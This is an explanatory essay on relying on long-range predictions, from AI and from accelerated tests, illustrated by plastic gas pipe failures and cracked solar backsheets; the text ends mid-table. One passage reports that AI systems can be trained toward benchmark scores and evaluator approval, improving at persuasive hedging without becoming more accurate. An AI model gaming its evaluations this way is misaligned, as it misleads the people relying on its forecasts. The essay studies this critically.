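# Overseeing AI predictions that cannot be verified until long after decisions are made

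## Predictions acted on before they can be checked

Institutions often have to act on a prediction long before anyone can check whether it was right. A water utility buries pipe that should last fifty years, and a drug regulator approves a medicine whose rarest harms may take years to appear. Engineers and doctors made such predictions long before computers did, and AI systems now make them in large numbers. The people who receive these predictions must decide how much to rely on them before they can find out whether they are right.

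Suppose a utility has to replace 100 kilometres of leaking water main. A supplier offers pipe made of a new plastic at a lower price, with two years of clean test results and a report in which an AI system estimates that it will last 50 years. If the utility buys the pipe and the estimate is wrong, breaks may start in the 2040s, and the roads above them will have to be dug up. If it refuses and the estimate is right, it will have overpaid for every kilometre. Delaying the decision also costs money because the old main is already leaking.

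Builders already make decisions before they can check the predictions behind them. At its data centre campus in Rosemount, Minnesota, Meta is using a concrete mix optimised by an algorithm. ENR's *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center* reports that the mix reaches a strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch 43% faster and cuts embodied carbon, the emissions from making the material, by 35%. A laboratory can check the strength figure within weeks, but neither figure measures how the concrete will hold up over decades.

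### Terms and scores

The *verification lag* is the time between acting on a prediction and being able to observe whether it was right. For the utility it is 50 years, because the prediction cannot be confirmed sooner, although heavy breakage in year eight would already disprove it.

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of the late outcome that matters, such as tumour size in place of survival, or the early strength of concrete in place of its durability. It is useful only to the extent that it tracks that outcome, so even a perfect measurement can mislead. In the pipe data that WaterWorld's *Q&A* discusses, lead and galvanised steel survived structurally for longer than any other material, and lead pipe had a better than even chance of lasting well beyond 75 years. Lead is an excellent material by that measure, but utilities dig it up because it poisons the water.

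*Extrapolation* means using a relation found in one range of conditions or times to predict outside that range. Predicting a 50-year life from two years of data is extrapolation in time. Engineers also extrapolate across conditions, for example from accelerated tests, which apply harsher conditions than normal use so that failures appear sooner. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, calls extrapolation beyond the training data "particularly hazardous" for structural materials, because errors have serious consequences.

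A *back-test* checks a prediction method on past cases whose outcomes the testers know but withhold from it. One could give a model only what utilities knew in 1980 about the pipes they were laying, then compare its predictions with the breaks that have occurred since. This comes closest to avoiding the long wait for outcomes, but it covers the materials of 1980, not the new plastic.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an adviser gives a 90% chance to each of 200 claims, about 180 should come true. Calibration alone does not make an adviser useful, because an adviser who quotes the average survival rate for every pipe will be well calibrated but will not help anyone choose between two pipes.

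Two formulas score individual forecasts, and lower scores are better for both as defined here. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an adviser gives a section of pipe a 90% chance of surviving ten years. If it survives, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01; if it breaks, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 if the pipe survives and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 if it breaks.

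The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes in a 70% chance of survival expects a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse 0.25 by saying 90%. The two rules differ in how they score near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If a pipe breaks after a forecast of 99% survival, the Brier score is 0.98, and after a forecast of 99.9% it is just under 1. The logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9. This difference matters for claims that a disaster will almost never happen. Neither score can be calculated until the outcome is known.

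### A thousand units, two years, no failures

The supplier's two years without a failure let us estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If 1,000 units ran for those two years, the test covers 2,000 unit-years. We can assume for now that the failure rate is constant, so that a unit is as likely to fail in its first year as in its thirtieth. If that rate is λ a year, the probability of seeing no failures is e^(−2000λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 0.0015. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%, so 0.15% a year is the 95% upper bound. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the equivalent lower bound on the average time between failures as T/(−ln α), where T is the total test time and α is the accepted chance of error. In this example, the bound is about 668 years.

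The chance that a unit fails within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), so at the trial's upper bound of 0.15% a year, the risk is 4.4% over 30 years and 7.2% over 50. (Adding up the annual risks gives nearly the same answer when the total is small, but overstates larger risks. At 2% a year, the sum over 30 years is 60%, but the actual risk is 45%.) The true 30-year risk may be far lower, even zero, but the trial cannot exclude 4.4%. To lower the 50-year bound to 1%, the supplier would have had to run about 7,500 units for two years without a failure.

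All of this assumes a constant failure rate, which many products do not have. NIST describes the usual pattern as a "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate starts high because of defects, falls to a long flat stretch, then rises as the material wears out. Suppose the new plastic undergoes a slow chemical change that causes no failures for ten years and then breaks 5% of the surviving pipes each year. By year 30, 64% of them will have failed. The two-year trial would have found no failures, just as it would for a pipe that lasts forever. Testing a million pipes for two years would not have helped, because the failures begin only after ten.

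Real pipes do not follow the flat line either. WaterWorld reports that polybutylene and polyethylene pipes failed at a high rate early in life and at a lower rate afterwards, which is consistent with defects in manufacture or installation. In a thesis that used more than 10 million pipe-year records from four countries, Laven found that the break rate peaks at around 40 years of age and then declines for several decades, perhaps because the weakest pipes are gone by then. The first two years of data would not have been enough to predict that curve.

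More sophisticated curve-fitting does not solve this problem. The precision of a failure-rate estimate depends mainly on the number of failures. According to NIST's handbook, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Several curves may fit the observed failures about equally well but differ by orders of magnitude where there are few data. The handbook compares choosing a model on fit alone to "extrapolating from quicksand to a mirage". It recommends choosing a curve for a theoretical reason, or at least because it has worked before for the same *failure mechanism*, the physical or chemical process that causes the failure.

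### Three kinds of AI claim

"The AI predicts 50 years" can describe three quite different procedures, and the utility needs to find out which one the supplier used.

The predictor may be a statistical model fitted to test data. *Artificial Intelligence for Instability in Inorganic Perovskites* (2026), a review of work on a family of solar-cell materials, describes models by Dunlap-Shohl and colleagues that use a cell's early electrical behaviour and its surroundings to predict T80, the time until its performance has dropped to 80% of the starting value. The problem of the clean trial applies fully to these models. According to the review, models should extrapolate only while the dominant failure mechanism stays the same, or where researchers understand how one mechanism maps onto another, and should widen their uncertainty if a switch is likely. This rule is sensible but hard to follow,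 because a short test may contain no trace of the mechanism that takes over later.

Making a model more flexible does not supply the missing knowledge. *Statistical and Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Degradation of Polymeric Materials* (2026) developed conventional statistical models and neural networks for the plastics in solar panels, using data sets that were small even after years of experiments. Models with built-in physical and chemical knowledge tended to predict outdoor aging more reliably. Outdoor exposure is often *out-of-distribution* for a model trained on laboratory data, meaning that conditions differ from those in its training data, so the model has to rely on chemical knowledge that the data cannot provide.

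The claim may instead come from a fast imitation of a physical simulation. Engineers run a slow simulation many times with different inputs and train a neural network on the results, which then gives approximate answers in a fraction of a second. This is attractive for studying ageing inside a nuclear reactor, where several stresses act together and experiments are slow. Queen's Gazette's *Using AI to predict how nuclear reactor materials age* describes how the researcher Meng Li combines laboratory work with simulations to study heat and radiation jointly. Anyone with the original simulation can test the imitation today on new inputs. But that test only measures agreement with the simulation, so an imitation can pass it perfectly and still miss a reaction that embrittles the pipe in year 15, if the simulation leaves that reaction out.

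The estimate may instead come from asking a language model. Its answer, "50 to 100 years", then draws on whatever text about similar plastics was in the training data, which may well include the standards literature and manufacturers' brochures. The answer may be good, but it comes with no data set, no stated mechanism and no error bar that anyone can recompute. Current models can also write and run a statistical analysis or a simulation. In that case the utility should judge the analysis, because the fluent text around it adds no evidence.

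### What changes when the claim comes from an AI system

A track record for 50-year predictions takes at least 50 years to build, and AI developers now replace their models within months. On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Earlier that year it had released four of its smaller models in 106 days (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). Specialised tools are also replaced quickly. Meta (2025) described its concrete-design tool in July 2025, and Meta's *AI for American Produced Cement and Concrete* (2026) announced an improved one the following March. By the time a mix designed with the first tool is ten years old and its condition can be compared with the predictions, probably nobody will still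 be using that tool. Meta did release the data behind the Rosemount mix, so later engineers can at least compare those early measurements with how the concrete ages.

AI can also produce many predictions with little effort, which creates a selection problem. If 100 candidate plastics would all last 40 years, and a model's predictions are unbiased with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 years, the highest prediction will on average be about 65 years. The supplier brings that plastic to the utility, so the buyer receives a claim that is about 25 years too long even though the model is unbiased. Meta's tool uses Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose which mix to test next. The next laboratory test exposes a chance overestimate of strength within weeks, but no test of durability over 50 years gives a result in time to inform the decision.

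When many users rely on the same model, they can all make the same error. Suppose that 100 utilities each consult a separate adviser, and each adviser has a 5% chance of approving a bad pipe. On average, five utilities will install it. If all 100 consult the same model, the expected number is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none install it and a 5% chance that all of them do. Five utilities could borrow crews and pipe from their neighbours, but 100 could not, because their neighbours would have the same problem. Before the pipe failed, the agreement among the utilities would also have looked like confirmation that it was sound.

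Finally, developers may have trained the system, deliberately or not, to satisfy the people and tests that check it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that benchmark results feed into the *reward signal*, the number that training pushes an AI system to increase, so scores rise without the system necessarily becoming more reliable in use. It cites OpenAI's disclosure, in the GPT-4 technical report, that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data. The essay overstates how quickly models adapt when it describes them adapting during an evaluation; mostly the adaptation happens between versions, when developers train the next one. Even this slower adaptation is a problem for long-range predictions, because reviewers can reward a durability estimate for being well argued and suitably hedged but can't yet reward it for being right,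 so a system may get better at arguing and hedging without becoming more accurate.

### Human experts wait just as long

Much of this is also true of people, which is the best argument against holding AI claims to a special standard. An engineer who approves a pipe at 45 will be dead or long retired when the 50 years are up. People chose lead pipes, and later the polybutylene that failed early, without any help from AI. Consultants have clients to please, and engineers who learned from the same textbooks share errors. Few consultants or engineers keep a scored list of their old predictions, so there is often no human record to compare with the AI's.

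Statistical models are easier to back-test than engineers' judgment. A team can freeze a model, withhold the past 30 years of data from it, and test its predictions on thousands of pipes, but engineers cannot forget which materials failed. This advantage is smaller for language models because their training text may already contain the outcomes.

Human experts do have continuity of method. A standards committee can record failures of one material for 40 years and revise one formula as they come in, even as its members change. The same is possible for AI if somebody archives the model, the data and the prediction. At present, the buyer has to insist on this archiving.

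People also disagree about who should carry the burden of proof in the meantime. AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* would put it on developers, after a study of eight tools that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a borrower will repay. All seven of the study's criticisms applied to all eight tools. That finding does not carry over to pipes, because materials obey chemistry in a way that people do not, but the demand for evidence still applies, and meeting it need not take 50 years. The city of Sugar Land, Texas, tested whether machine learning would improve its priorities for pipe repair, using only the work orders, inventory and consequence ratings that most utilities already hold. Poudel and Surface (2026) report in *Probing Hype Between Pipes* that the city's experience suggests traditional risk scores remain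 reliable with data of that quality, though better data might change the answer. Ranking repairs is easier than predicting the life of a new plastic, but a utility can still ask its supplier for the same comparison with its current method, using its own records, before signing a contract.

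## Plastic gas pipe rated for decades from months of testing

Manufacturers cannot wait 50 years to sell a pipe, so they rely on accelerated tests. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of satellite builders, who may have eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. American gas companies buried hundreds of thousands of miles of plastic pipe based on tests that lasted little more than a year. Some of that pipe cracked early and people died, so federal investigators re-examined the laboratory notebooks.

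### How an accelerated test works

The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker calculate that a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week would have a median life of about ten months at 16 loads a day, provided that wear depends only on the number of loads. A buried gas pipe is already in constant use, so its testers have to raise the pressure or the temperature instead. They then need to know how much sooner the pipe fails under the harsher conditions.

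To find out, engineers test groups of units at several levels of stress and record when each unit fails. In one test that the review reproduces, engineers wanted to know how reliable an electronic device would be over 30,000 hours at 10 °C. None of the 30 units tested at 10 °C failed, but 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. The engineers therefore estimated life at 10 °C almost entirely from the hotter units, using a formula that relates temperature to life.

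The usual formula comes from chemistry. In the late 1800s Svante Arrhenius found that the rate R of a simple reaction depends on temperature as

R = γ exp(−Ea / kT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (1/11,605 electronvolts per kelvin) and γ is a constant for the material. Ea is the *activation energy*, the minimum energy the reaction needs to occur. If a unit fails once the reaction has gone a certain distance, doubling the rate halves the life. The *acceleration factor*, meaning the hours of normal use that one test hour stands for, is the ratio of the two rates:

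AF = exp[11,605 × Ea × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

A product meant for use at 25 °C (298.15 K) might be tested at 85 °C (358.15 K). The temperature part, 11,605 × (1/298.15 − 1/358.15), is 6.52. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV), the factor is exp(4.56), or about 96, so 1,000 test hours represent 11 years of use. With 0.5 eV, the factor is about 26, and the same test represents 3 years. Covering 50 years would take about six months of testing in the first case and nearly two years in the second.

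Uncertainty this large is common. Engineers estimate the activation energy from failures at several temperatures or from experience with similar products. For one glued electronic part, engineers estimated it from experience at 0.4 to 0.6 eV, so an hour at 120 °C could be equivalent to anywhere from 13 to 46 hours at 50 °C. The review instead uses the term "quasi-activation energy", because most products degrade through several chemical steps and engineers can only hope that one of them determines the overall rate.

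Even when engineers have the right activation energy for the failure they see in testing, a product can fail sooner than they predict because of a second mechanism. Suppose that at 85 °C, reaction A would destroy a product after 1,000 hours and reaction B after 5,000, so every failure in the test comes from A. If A has an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the engineers correctly calculate that A will take 11 years at 25 °C. But if B has an activation energy of 0.3 eV, cooling slows it by a factor of only 7, and B destroys the product after 4 years.

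### Reading a pipe's strength off a straight line

When plastic began to compete with steel for water and gas lines in the 1950s, American manufacturers had no agreed way to rate its strength. *Brittle-Like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998), an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account of how they responded. In January 1963 a committee of the trade group that soon became the Plastics Pipe Institute (PPI) issued a test procedure. ASTM, a body that publishes technical standards, adopted it in 1969 as ASTM D2837.

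Under this procedure, the maker of the material puts lengths of pipe under constant internal pressure at 73 °F (23 °C) and records how long each takes to rupture. The pressure accelerates the test, since the temperature stays close to normal. The testers express the load as *hoop stress*, the pull around the circumference of the pipe wall, in pounds per square inch (psi). Some specimens burst within 10 hours. Specimens at lower stresses last longer, and at least one must last 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The testers plot stress against time on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it to 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The stress at that point is the material's long-term strength.

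On such axes, a straight line means that strength falls by the same percentage each time the duration grows tenfold. Suppose a plastic bursts after 10 hours at 2,000 psi and after 10,000 hours at 1,600 psi. Its strength falls about 7% with each tenfold increase in duration, reaching 1,485 psi at 100,000 hours. Extending the line to 50 years lowers the strength by only another 5%.

The procedure sorts materials into classes, and this plastic would go into the 1,250 psi class, which covers strengths from 1,200 to 1,520 psi. Multiplying 1,250 psi by a *design factor*, which was 0.32 at the time of the investigation, gives a permitted stress of 400 psi. Code writers intended this factor to cover soil loads, variations in manufacture, harsh environments and errors in the rating procedure itself.

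The 100,000-hour value is an estimate of a pipe's strength after 11 years, not a guarantee of how long the pipe will last. Gas companies left pipe in the ground for much longer than that, and they had little reason to worry because its estimated strength fell so slowly.

### Why the line bent

Polyethylene, the plastic in most of these pipes, can fail under pressure in two ways. At high stress, the wall stretches and balloons until it tears, which engineers call ductile failure. At lower stress, a small crack can start at one point and grow slowly through the wall, leaving a narrow slit with little or no visible deformation. The NTSB calls this brittle-like cracking. Lowering the stress delays ductile failure far more than it delays cracking, so below some stress the pipe cracks first. Below that stress, the line on the graph falls more steeply.

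The PPI procedure treated both kinds of rupture as points on the same line. Its statistical checks rejected materials whose data scattered too much or departed from a straight line before 10,000 hours, but a material whose line bent at 20,000 hours could pass all of them.

Suppose the line for the made-up plastic above bends at 20,000 hours, after which strength halves with every tenfold increase in time. The plastic's strength is then about 960 psi after 11 years and 620 psi after 50. Both are above the permitted 400 psi, so gas pressure alone would not break the pipe. But if we crudely assume that a rock pressing on the pipe doubles the stress at that spot to 800 psi, the wall fails after about 21 years. Extending the original straight line gives more than two billion years, which should have made people doubt the line.

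In January 1963, the same month the committee issued its procedure, an engineer named Mruk published a paper suggesting that the line would bend downward. Another paper followed in 1971. But most of the laboratory data, taken at 73 °F, supported the straight line. The American industry did not accept until the late 1970s and early 1980s that hot tests could speed up failures that would take far longer at normal temperatures. Those tests showed the bend, at a time that varied with the brand of polyethylene.

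### Waterloo and San Juan

On 17 October 1994 a gas explosion destroyed a bar in Waterloo, Iowa, killing six people and injuring seven. The gas came from a half-inch plastic pipe that had cracked where it joined a steel main. The pipe was made in 1970 and had been in the ground since 1971, about 23 years. Investigators found signs that settling soil had bent it at the joint. In November 1996 an explosion in San Juan, Puerto Rico, killed 33 people and injured 69. The cracked pipe there dated from 1982, so it was only 14 years old. The ground under it had also settled, apparently because the pipe lacked proper support.

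The NTSB lists similar accidents going back to 1971, nearly all of which involved something pressing on or bending the pipe. It concluded that the rating procedure "may have overrated" much of the plastic gas pipe made from the 1960s to the early 1980s. The poor installation mattered too, and at Waterloo the investigators could not determine how much more crack resistance the pipe would have needed to survive. But settling soil and stray rocks are normal hazards for buried pipe, and engineers had accepted them partly because the plastic stretched rather than cracked in short tests.

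The investigators wanted to know how common such cracks were nationwide, but federal accident data were too poor to judge the long-term performance of plastic pipe, so they asked more than 20 experts and several gas companies. Four large companies had usable statistics, and three of those said brittle-like cracking was the second most common way their plastic pipe failed. One counted at least 77 such failures in 1996. The country already had about 215,000 miles of plastic gas pipe by 1982, so decades of outcomes were available in principle, but nobody had recorded them in a form that could test the prediction.

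The records at Waterloo had the same weakness. Midwest Gas, which ran the system there, kept a database of leaks that classed pipe as "plastic" without naming the manufacturer, partly because it assumed that all pipe meeting the industry specification would perform alike. Because the company trusted the rating, it didn't keep the records that might have shown the rating was wrong. If 2% of the pipe in a network leaks ten times as often as the rest, the average leak rate rises by only 18%, so a bad brand can go unnoticed in the figures for plastic as a whole. After the explosion, Midwest Gas spent several months matching leaks to manufacturers and found that Century, the brand that had failed, leaked significantly more than the others. It could have done this analysis earlier.

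### A test that caught the problem in 1972

Union Carbide made the resin, the raw plastic, for the Waterloo pipe. It began selling the resin with fewer data points than the PPI procedure called for, relying partly on tests of a similar black resin. Tests for the missing points began in December 1970, six months after the factory had made the Waterloo pipe. The NTSB also found that Union Carbide had omitted unfavourable results for the black resin from its application to the PPI, which did not verify the data it received. The employee in charge believed he could discard results he judged unrepresentative, and the company argued that the omitted results may have been invalid.

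Even an honest and complete application could have led to the same rating. Union Carbide's data on the gas pipe resin did support it. The company's notebooks also showed an early change from ductile to brittle failure, but the rating procedure gave no weight to how a specimen broke.

A gas company in Minneapolis, Minnegasco, did better with a simpler method. It held pipe under pressure for 1,000 hours, or six weeks, at 73 °F and at 100 °F. It then went beyond the standards by keeping specimens under pressure until they burst, so that it could rank the brands. In March 1972 its laboratory reported that no pipe made from the Union Carbide resin could consistently pass at 100 °F, and that at 73 °F the resin did worse than plastics the company already used. Minnegasco rejected the resin. Its test compared a new material with familiar ones under the same conditions, which is much easier than predicting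 a lifetime, and the company could make its purchasing decision without a lifetime prediction.

The gas company in Waterloo had no such programme. In 1970 it had started buying all its plastic pipe from Century, a new manufacturer that offered attractive terms and said its pipe had the same formulation as DuPont's. Minnegasco's report was internal. The Gas Research Institute later tested many pipe materials for crack growth, but it often published the results with code names for the materials, so an ordinary gas company could not tell whether its own pipe had tested badly.

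### A new standard, and old pipe in the ground

In 1985 Mruk compared laboratory results for six polyethylene materials with their record in use. Materials had good field records, over as much as 20 years, if hot tests indicated that their line stayed straight to 100,000 hours. Those whose line bent earlier had poor or questionable records. The sample was small, but the comparison tested the prediction against real outcomes, which the original procedure had never done.

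Manufacturers agreed that year to stop listing materials that failed this check. The PPI applied the rule from January 1986, and ASTM added it to D2837 in 1988. This is the standard's *validation* step. The manufacturer bursts pipe at higher temperatures, where cracks grow faster, and uses the failure times to calculate when cracking would take over at 73 °F. A common formula for the time to failure, t, adds a term for the stress S to the Arrhenius relation:

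log t = A + B/T + (C/T) log S

The manufacturer fits the constants A, B and C to the cracking failures alone, so that ballooning failures do not obscure them. If the calculated cracking line crosses the ductile line before 100,000 hours, the material does not qualify for its rating. Gas pipe manufacturers must also show that the line at 73 °F stays straight for 50 years, according to *Polyethylene Gas Pipe…. Here Today, Here Tomorrow* by Sandstrum, Torres and Joiner. This is still extrapolation, but it now covers the failure mechanism that had caused the accidents.

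The new rules did not make pipe already underground any safer. In March 1999, more than four years after Waterloo and 13 years after the PPI changed its list, the federal pipeline regulator, RSPA, wrote to gas companies about Century pipe made between 1970 and 1973, some of which had failed in less than eight years. Its bulletin, *Potential Failure Due to Brittle-Like Cracking Certain Polyethylene Plastic Pipe* (1999), advised companies to check this pipe for leaks more often, stop pinching it shut during repairs and replace any section with a significant history of leaks. A second bulletin recommended that they identify all plastic pipe installed before 1982 and analyse its leaks.

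The NTSB had wanted the regulator to require monitoring and replacement, but both bulletins were advisory. By then, the company that owned the Waterloo system had replaced all its known Century pipe. Century had gone out of business in 1979, before the explosion, so it could not be held responsible for the pipe. This is a common difficulty when liability arises decades after a sale.

### The pitfalls of accelerated testing

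In the same year as the federal investigation, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that the extrapolation in accelerated tests raises serious concerns. The pipe case breaks several of the practical rules in their later review.

The most important rule is that the test must produce the same failures as real use. Polyethylene pipe tested in the laboratory at 73 °F mostly ballooned, while pipe in the ground mostly cracked. It is also common for test conditions to be too harsh, which can cause failures that would never happen in service. Escobar and Meeker report that a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current in a test of light-emitting diodes. When engineers initially included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use. The only protection against either error is to examine how each unit failed,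 which takes more work than recording when it failed.

Testers should also accelerate whatever causes failures in the field. The pipe tests raised the internal pressure, although field failures rarely came from pressure alone. Designers of cast iron pipe calculated soil loads directly because they knew iron was brittle, but designers of plastic pipe largely left those loads out. The certification tests for solar panel backsheets similarly left out stresses.

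Escobar and Meeker note that accelerated tests usually have very little power to detect errors in the model close to the conditions of use. If all the ruptures before 10,000 hours are ductile, a machine-learned lifetime model trained on them has no more evidence of cracking than a straight line drawn through the same data. The review therefore recommends repeating the calculation under different assumptions. For one type of metal spring, the data could not rule out either of two models relating stress to life. One predicted that 10% of the springs would fail by 900 million cycles, and the other by 84 million. The PPI procedure assumed one shape for the relationship between stress and life and produced a single number, so buyers could not tell how much that number depended on the assumed shape.

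Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list extreme extrapolation among the pitfalls of accelerated testing, along with too few recorded failures and neglect of the time a product spends idle. The 2006 review quotes Evans, who thought an acceleration factor of 10 reasonable but called much larger ones "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". By that standard, the factors of 96 and 26 in the example above are both suspect. The pipe case suggests that limiting the factor is not enough. The PPI extended its line by a factor of ten and still missed the bend in some materials, whereas a much larger factor may be safe if the failure mechanism stays the same.

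Accelerated tests have also misled manufacturers of other products. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes a lead-acid battery that AT&T introduced in 1972 with a predicted life of 70 years, based on an accelerated test. AT&T installed hundreds of thousands, but problems began in 1978 and a large proportion needed replacement. In the 1980s, General Electric ended an accelerated test of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without failures. The first compressor failed in the field after a year and a half, when the company was on its way to having more than a million in service. Nearly all would eventually have failed early, and replacing them cost more than $450 million.

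### The evidence for newer polyethylene

Supporters of the pipe rating can argue that one assumption was wrong, that a better accelerated test exposed it, and that manufacturers then improved the plastic. Experts told the NTSB that most polyethylene pipe from the 1960s and early 1970s resisted cracking poorly, but that by the early 1980s only a minority of new pipe did. Several gas companies knew of no brittle-like cracks in their modern pipe.

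Sandstrum and colleagues at the resin maker BP Solvay examined pipe that had been under pressure at 60 °C for 42,000 to 147,547 hours (up to 17 years), far beyond the standard 10,000. Two materials had enough failures to check the standard extrapolation against later results. The first 10,000 hours of data gave estimated 100,000-hour strengths of 861 and 956 psi at 60 °C. Adding the later results raised the estimates to 905 and 966 psi, so the early ones were slightly too cautious, and the line of strength against time had not bent.

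The pipe also stayed tough after years under pressure. Every specimen in a burst test still ballooned before it broke. In a test that pulls on a notched sample until it cracks, one aged material lasted an average of 476 hours, and another had not cracked after 1,275 hours. Samples from the Waterloo pipe had lasted about 40 minutes in the same type of test. A difference that large is hard to attribute to laboratory variation.

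This is good evidence that the method can work when the failure mechanism does not change, but it comes from a company that sold the resin. The sample also leaves out materials that failed early, because it includes only those still on test after 40,000 hours. Only two of these allowed the full comparison, and none had a rock pressing on it. The inner wall of one pipe also lost most of its protection against oxidation, which polyethylene gets from additives. The time it resisted oxidation in a hot laboratory test fell from 69 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Pipe loses this protection faster at 60 °C than in cool soil, so the result does not mean that buried pipe is about to fail. It does suggest that oxidation could eventually become the main failure mechanism, and a check designed to find slow cracking might miss it.

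The field record is encouraging, but it was short when the investigators collected it. In 1998 the oldest pipe made under the 1986 rule was 12 years old, whereas the pipe at Waterloo had been in use for 23 years before its fatal failure. The oldest pipe made under the rule is now about 40 years old, so the first 50-year predictions for it can be checked in 2036.

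## Solar panel backsheets that passed certification and cracked in use

Solar panels typically come with a guarantee of 25 years or more, but their certification doesn't estimate how long they will last, whereas the gas pipe rating estimated strength 11 years ahead. Around 2010, manufacturers began putting a new plastic film on the backs of panels that met the certification standard, and some of it cracked right through within four years. The cracks came from the combined effects of ordinary sunlight, damp, heat and cold, which the certification tests did not combine as the weather does.

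### What certification is for

In a typical panel, a glass plate covers the front, and the cells and wiring sit in a soft plastic called the *encapsulant*. The *backsheet* is a layered plastic film that covers the back. It stiffens the panel and keeps out the weather. It also protects people from the voltages inside (Mitterhofer, Kempe and Gu, 2023, *Evaluation of Surface Crack Formation in Photovoltaic Backsheets*). If the backsheet cracks, water gets in and current leaks out. The inverter, which converts the panels' output for the grid, may then shut down, and anyone who handles the panel in wet weather risks a shock.

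Panels are certified under IEC 61215, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The abstract of the 2021 edition, *Terrestrial photovoltaic (PV) modules*, says that test results are not "a quantitative prediction of module lifetime". The tests in an earlier edition, sold by the British standards body BSI, were meant to show, "as far as possible within reasonable constraints of cost and time", that a panel could withstand prolonged exposure. According to Kinsey, in *Fraunhofer PV Durability Initiative for solar modules*, certification has helped to reduce early failures but is not enough to determine service life. In terms of the bathtub curve, it screens out early defects but gives little information about when wear will set in.

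### Four years to the first cracks

Most older backsheets had a polyester core between layers of fluorine-based plastic. Uličná, Arnold and colleagues report in *Material characterization of seven photovoltaic backsheets using seven accelerated test conditions* that the version with polyvinyl fluoride (PVF) has been in use since the 1980s with few problems. But it is relatively expensive, and there are concerns about recycling it. One of the first alternatives was AAA, a three-layer film based on polyamide, the family of plastics that includes nylon.

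AAA backsheets began to crack after as little as four years outdoors, and more than 90% had failed within seven years, according to *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021). About 12 gigawatts of panels had these backsheets, or roughly 48 million panels at 250 watts each. The backsheets' manufacturer went bankrupt, which made replacements harder to pay for.

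The panels at one solar plant in Arizona all came from one manufacturer but had four kinds of backsheet, which allowed an unplanned comparison. After seven years, according to a presentation on NIST's website, every polyamide backsheet had cracked along the metal ribbons that connect the cells. Every sheet with an outer layer of polyvinylidene fluoride (PVDF) had also cracked, as had the inner layer of every polyester sheet. The PVF sheets had no defects, but the owner replaced all the panels.

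Elsewhere, owners often discovered the cracks by accident. pv magazine's *A 10 GW time bomb* (2023) describes a German owner whose inverter kept failing, and whose 11-year-old panels turned out to have a checkerboard pattern of cracks on the back. An engineer estimated that 10 gigawatts of German panels could be affected, about 15% of the country's solar capacity, though this figure includes films other than AAA. Some severely damaged panels had lost little power, so electricity output was a poor proxy for safety. An owner who monitored only output could have missed the problem for years.

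pv magazine (2021) reported that 80% to 90% of the backsheets in some plants had cracked, compared with a low single-digit percentage in plants at similar sites that were only two years newer. Counting cracks could not show whether the newer plants had better film or would crack just as badly two years later.

### How the film failed

Ultraviolet (UV) light reflected from the ground reaches the back of a panel and makes the polyamide react with oxygen, so the outer layer becomes brittle and develops cracks a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. Ageing also makes the polypropylene in the core more crystalline, which probably makes it easier to tear. When the panel cools, its layers contract and pull on the weakened backsheet. In a computer model by Owen-Bellini and colleagues, the stress was greatest at −20 °C, over the ribbons, where the backsheet bulges outwards. A small surface crack there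 can grow through the whole backsheet.

Inspecting the film after a UV test might not have revealed the danger. Mitterhofer and colleagues aged AAA film under strong UV lamps and found no significant change in its surface under a microscope. When they stretched the film, new samples and those aged for 250 hours did not crack, but all the samples aged for 500 hours or more did. In film aged for 3,000 hours, most of the cracks had opened by the time it was 1.4% longer.

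Some backsheets also cracked from the inside, in the gaps between cells. NIST researchers suspected acetic acid, which a common encapsulant gives off as it degrades in sunlight. The acid can reach the backsheet through those gaps. Strips of polyamide that the researchers kept in the acid for five months cracked much worse than strips kept in water or air. A test of the backsheet by itself would miss this cause, because the acid comes from another part of the panel.

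### Combining the stresses

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and its partners developed *combined-accelerated stress testing*, or C-AST, to find such interactions. Small panels sit in a weathering chamber under lamps that imitate sunlight, and reflectors direct some of the light onto their backs. In the AAA test, panel temperature ranged from −20 °C to 90 °C and humidity from 28% to 95%. The chamber also sprayed the panels with water and bent them as a strong wind would. The designers try not to apply stresses that a panel could not encounter outdoors. The test saves time by repeating harsh conditions without the mild days in between.

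Owen-Bellini and colleagues put two four-cell panels with AAA backsheets through a tropical version of this test, one for 84 days and the other for 184. They also exposed two single-cell samples to heat or UV alone.

| Sample | Time at 90 °C | UV dose (at 340 nm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only | 2,000 hours | None | Powdery surface, little chemical change |
| UV only, at 45 °C | None | 2.16 MJ/m² | Slight chemical change |
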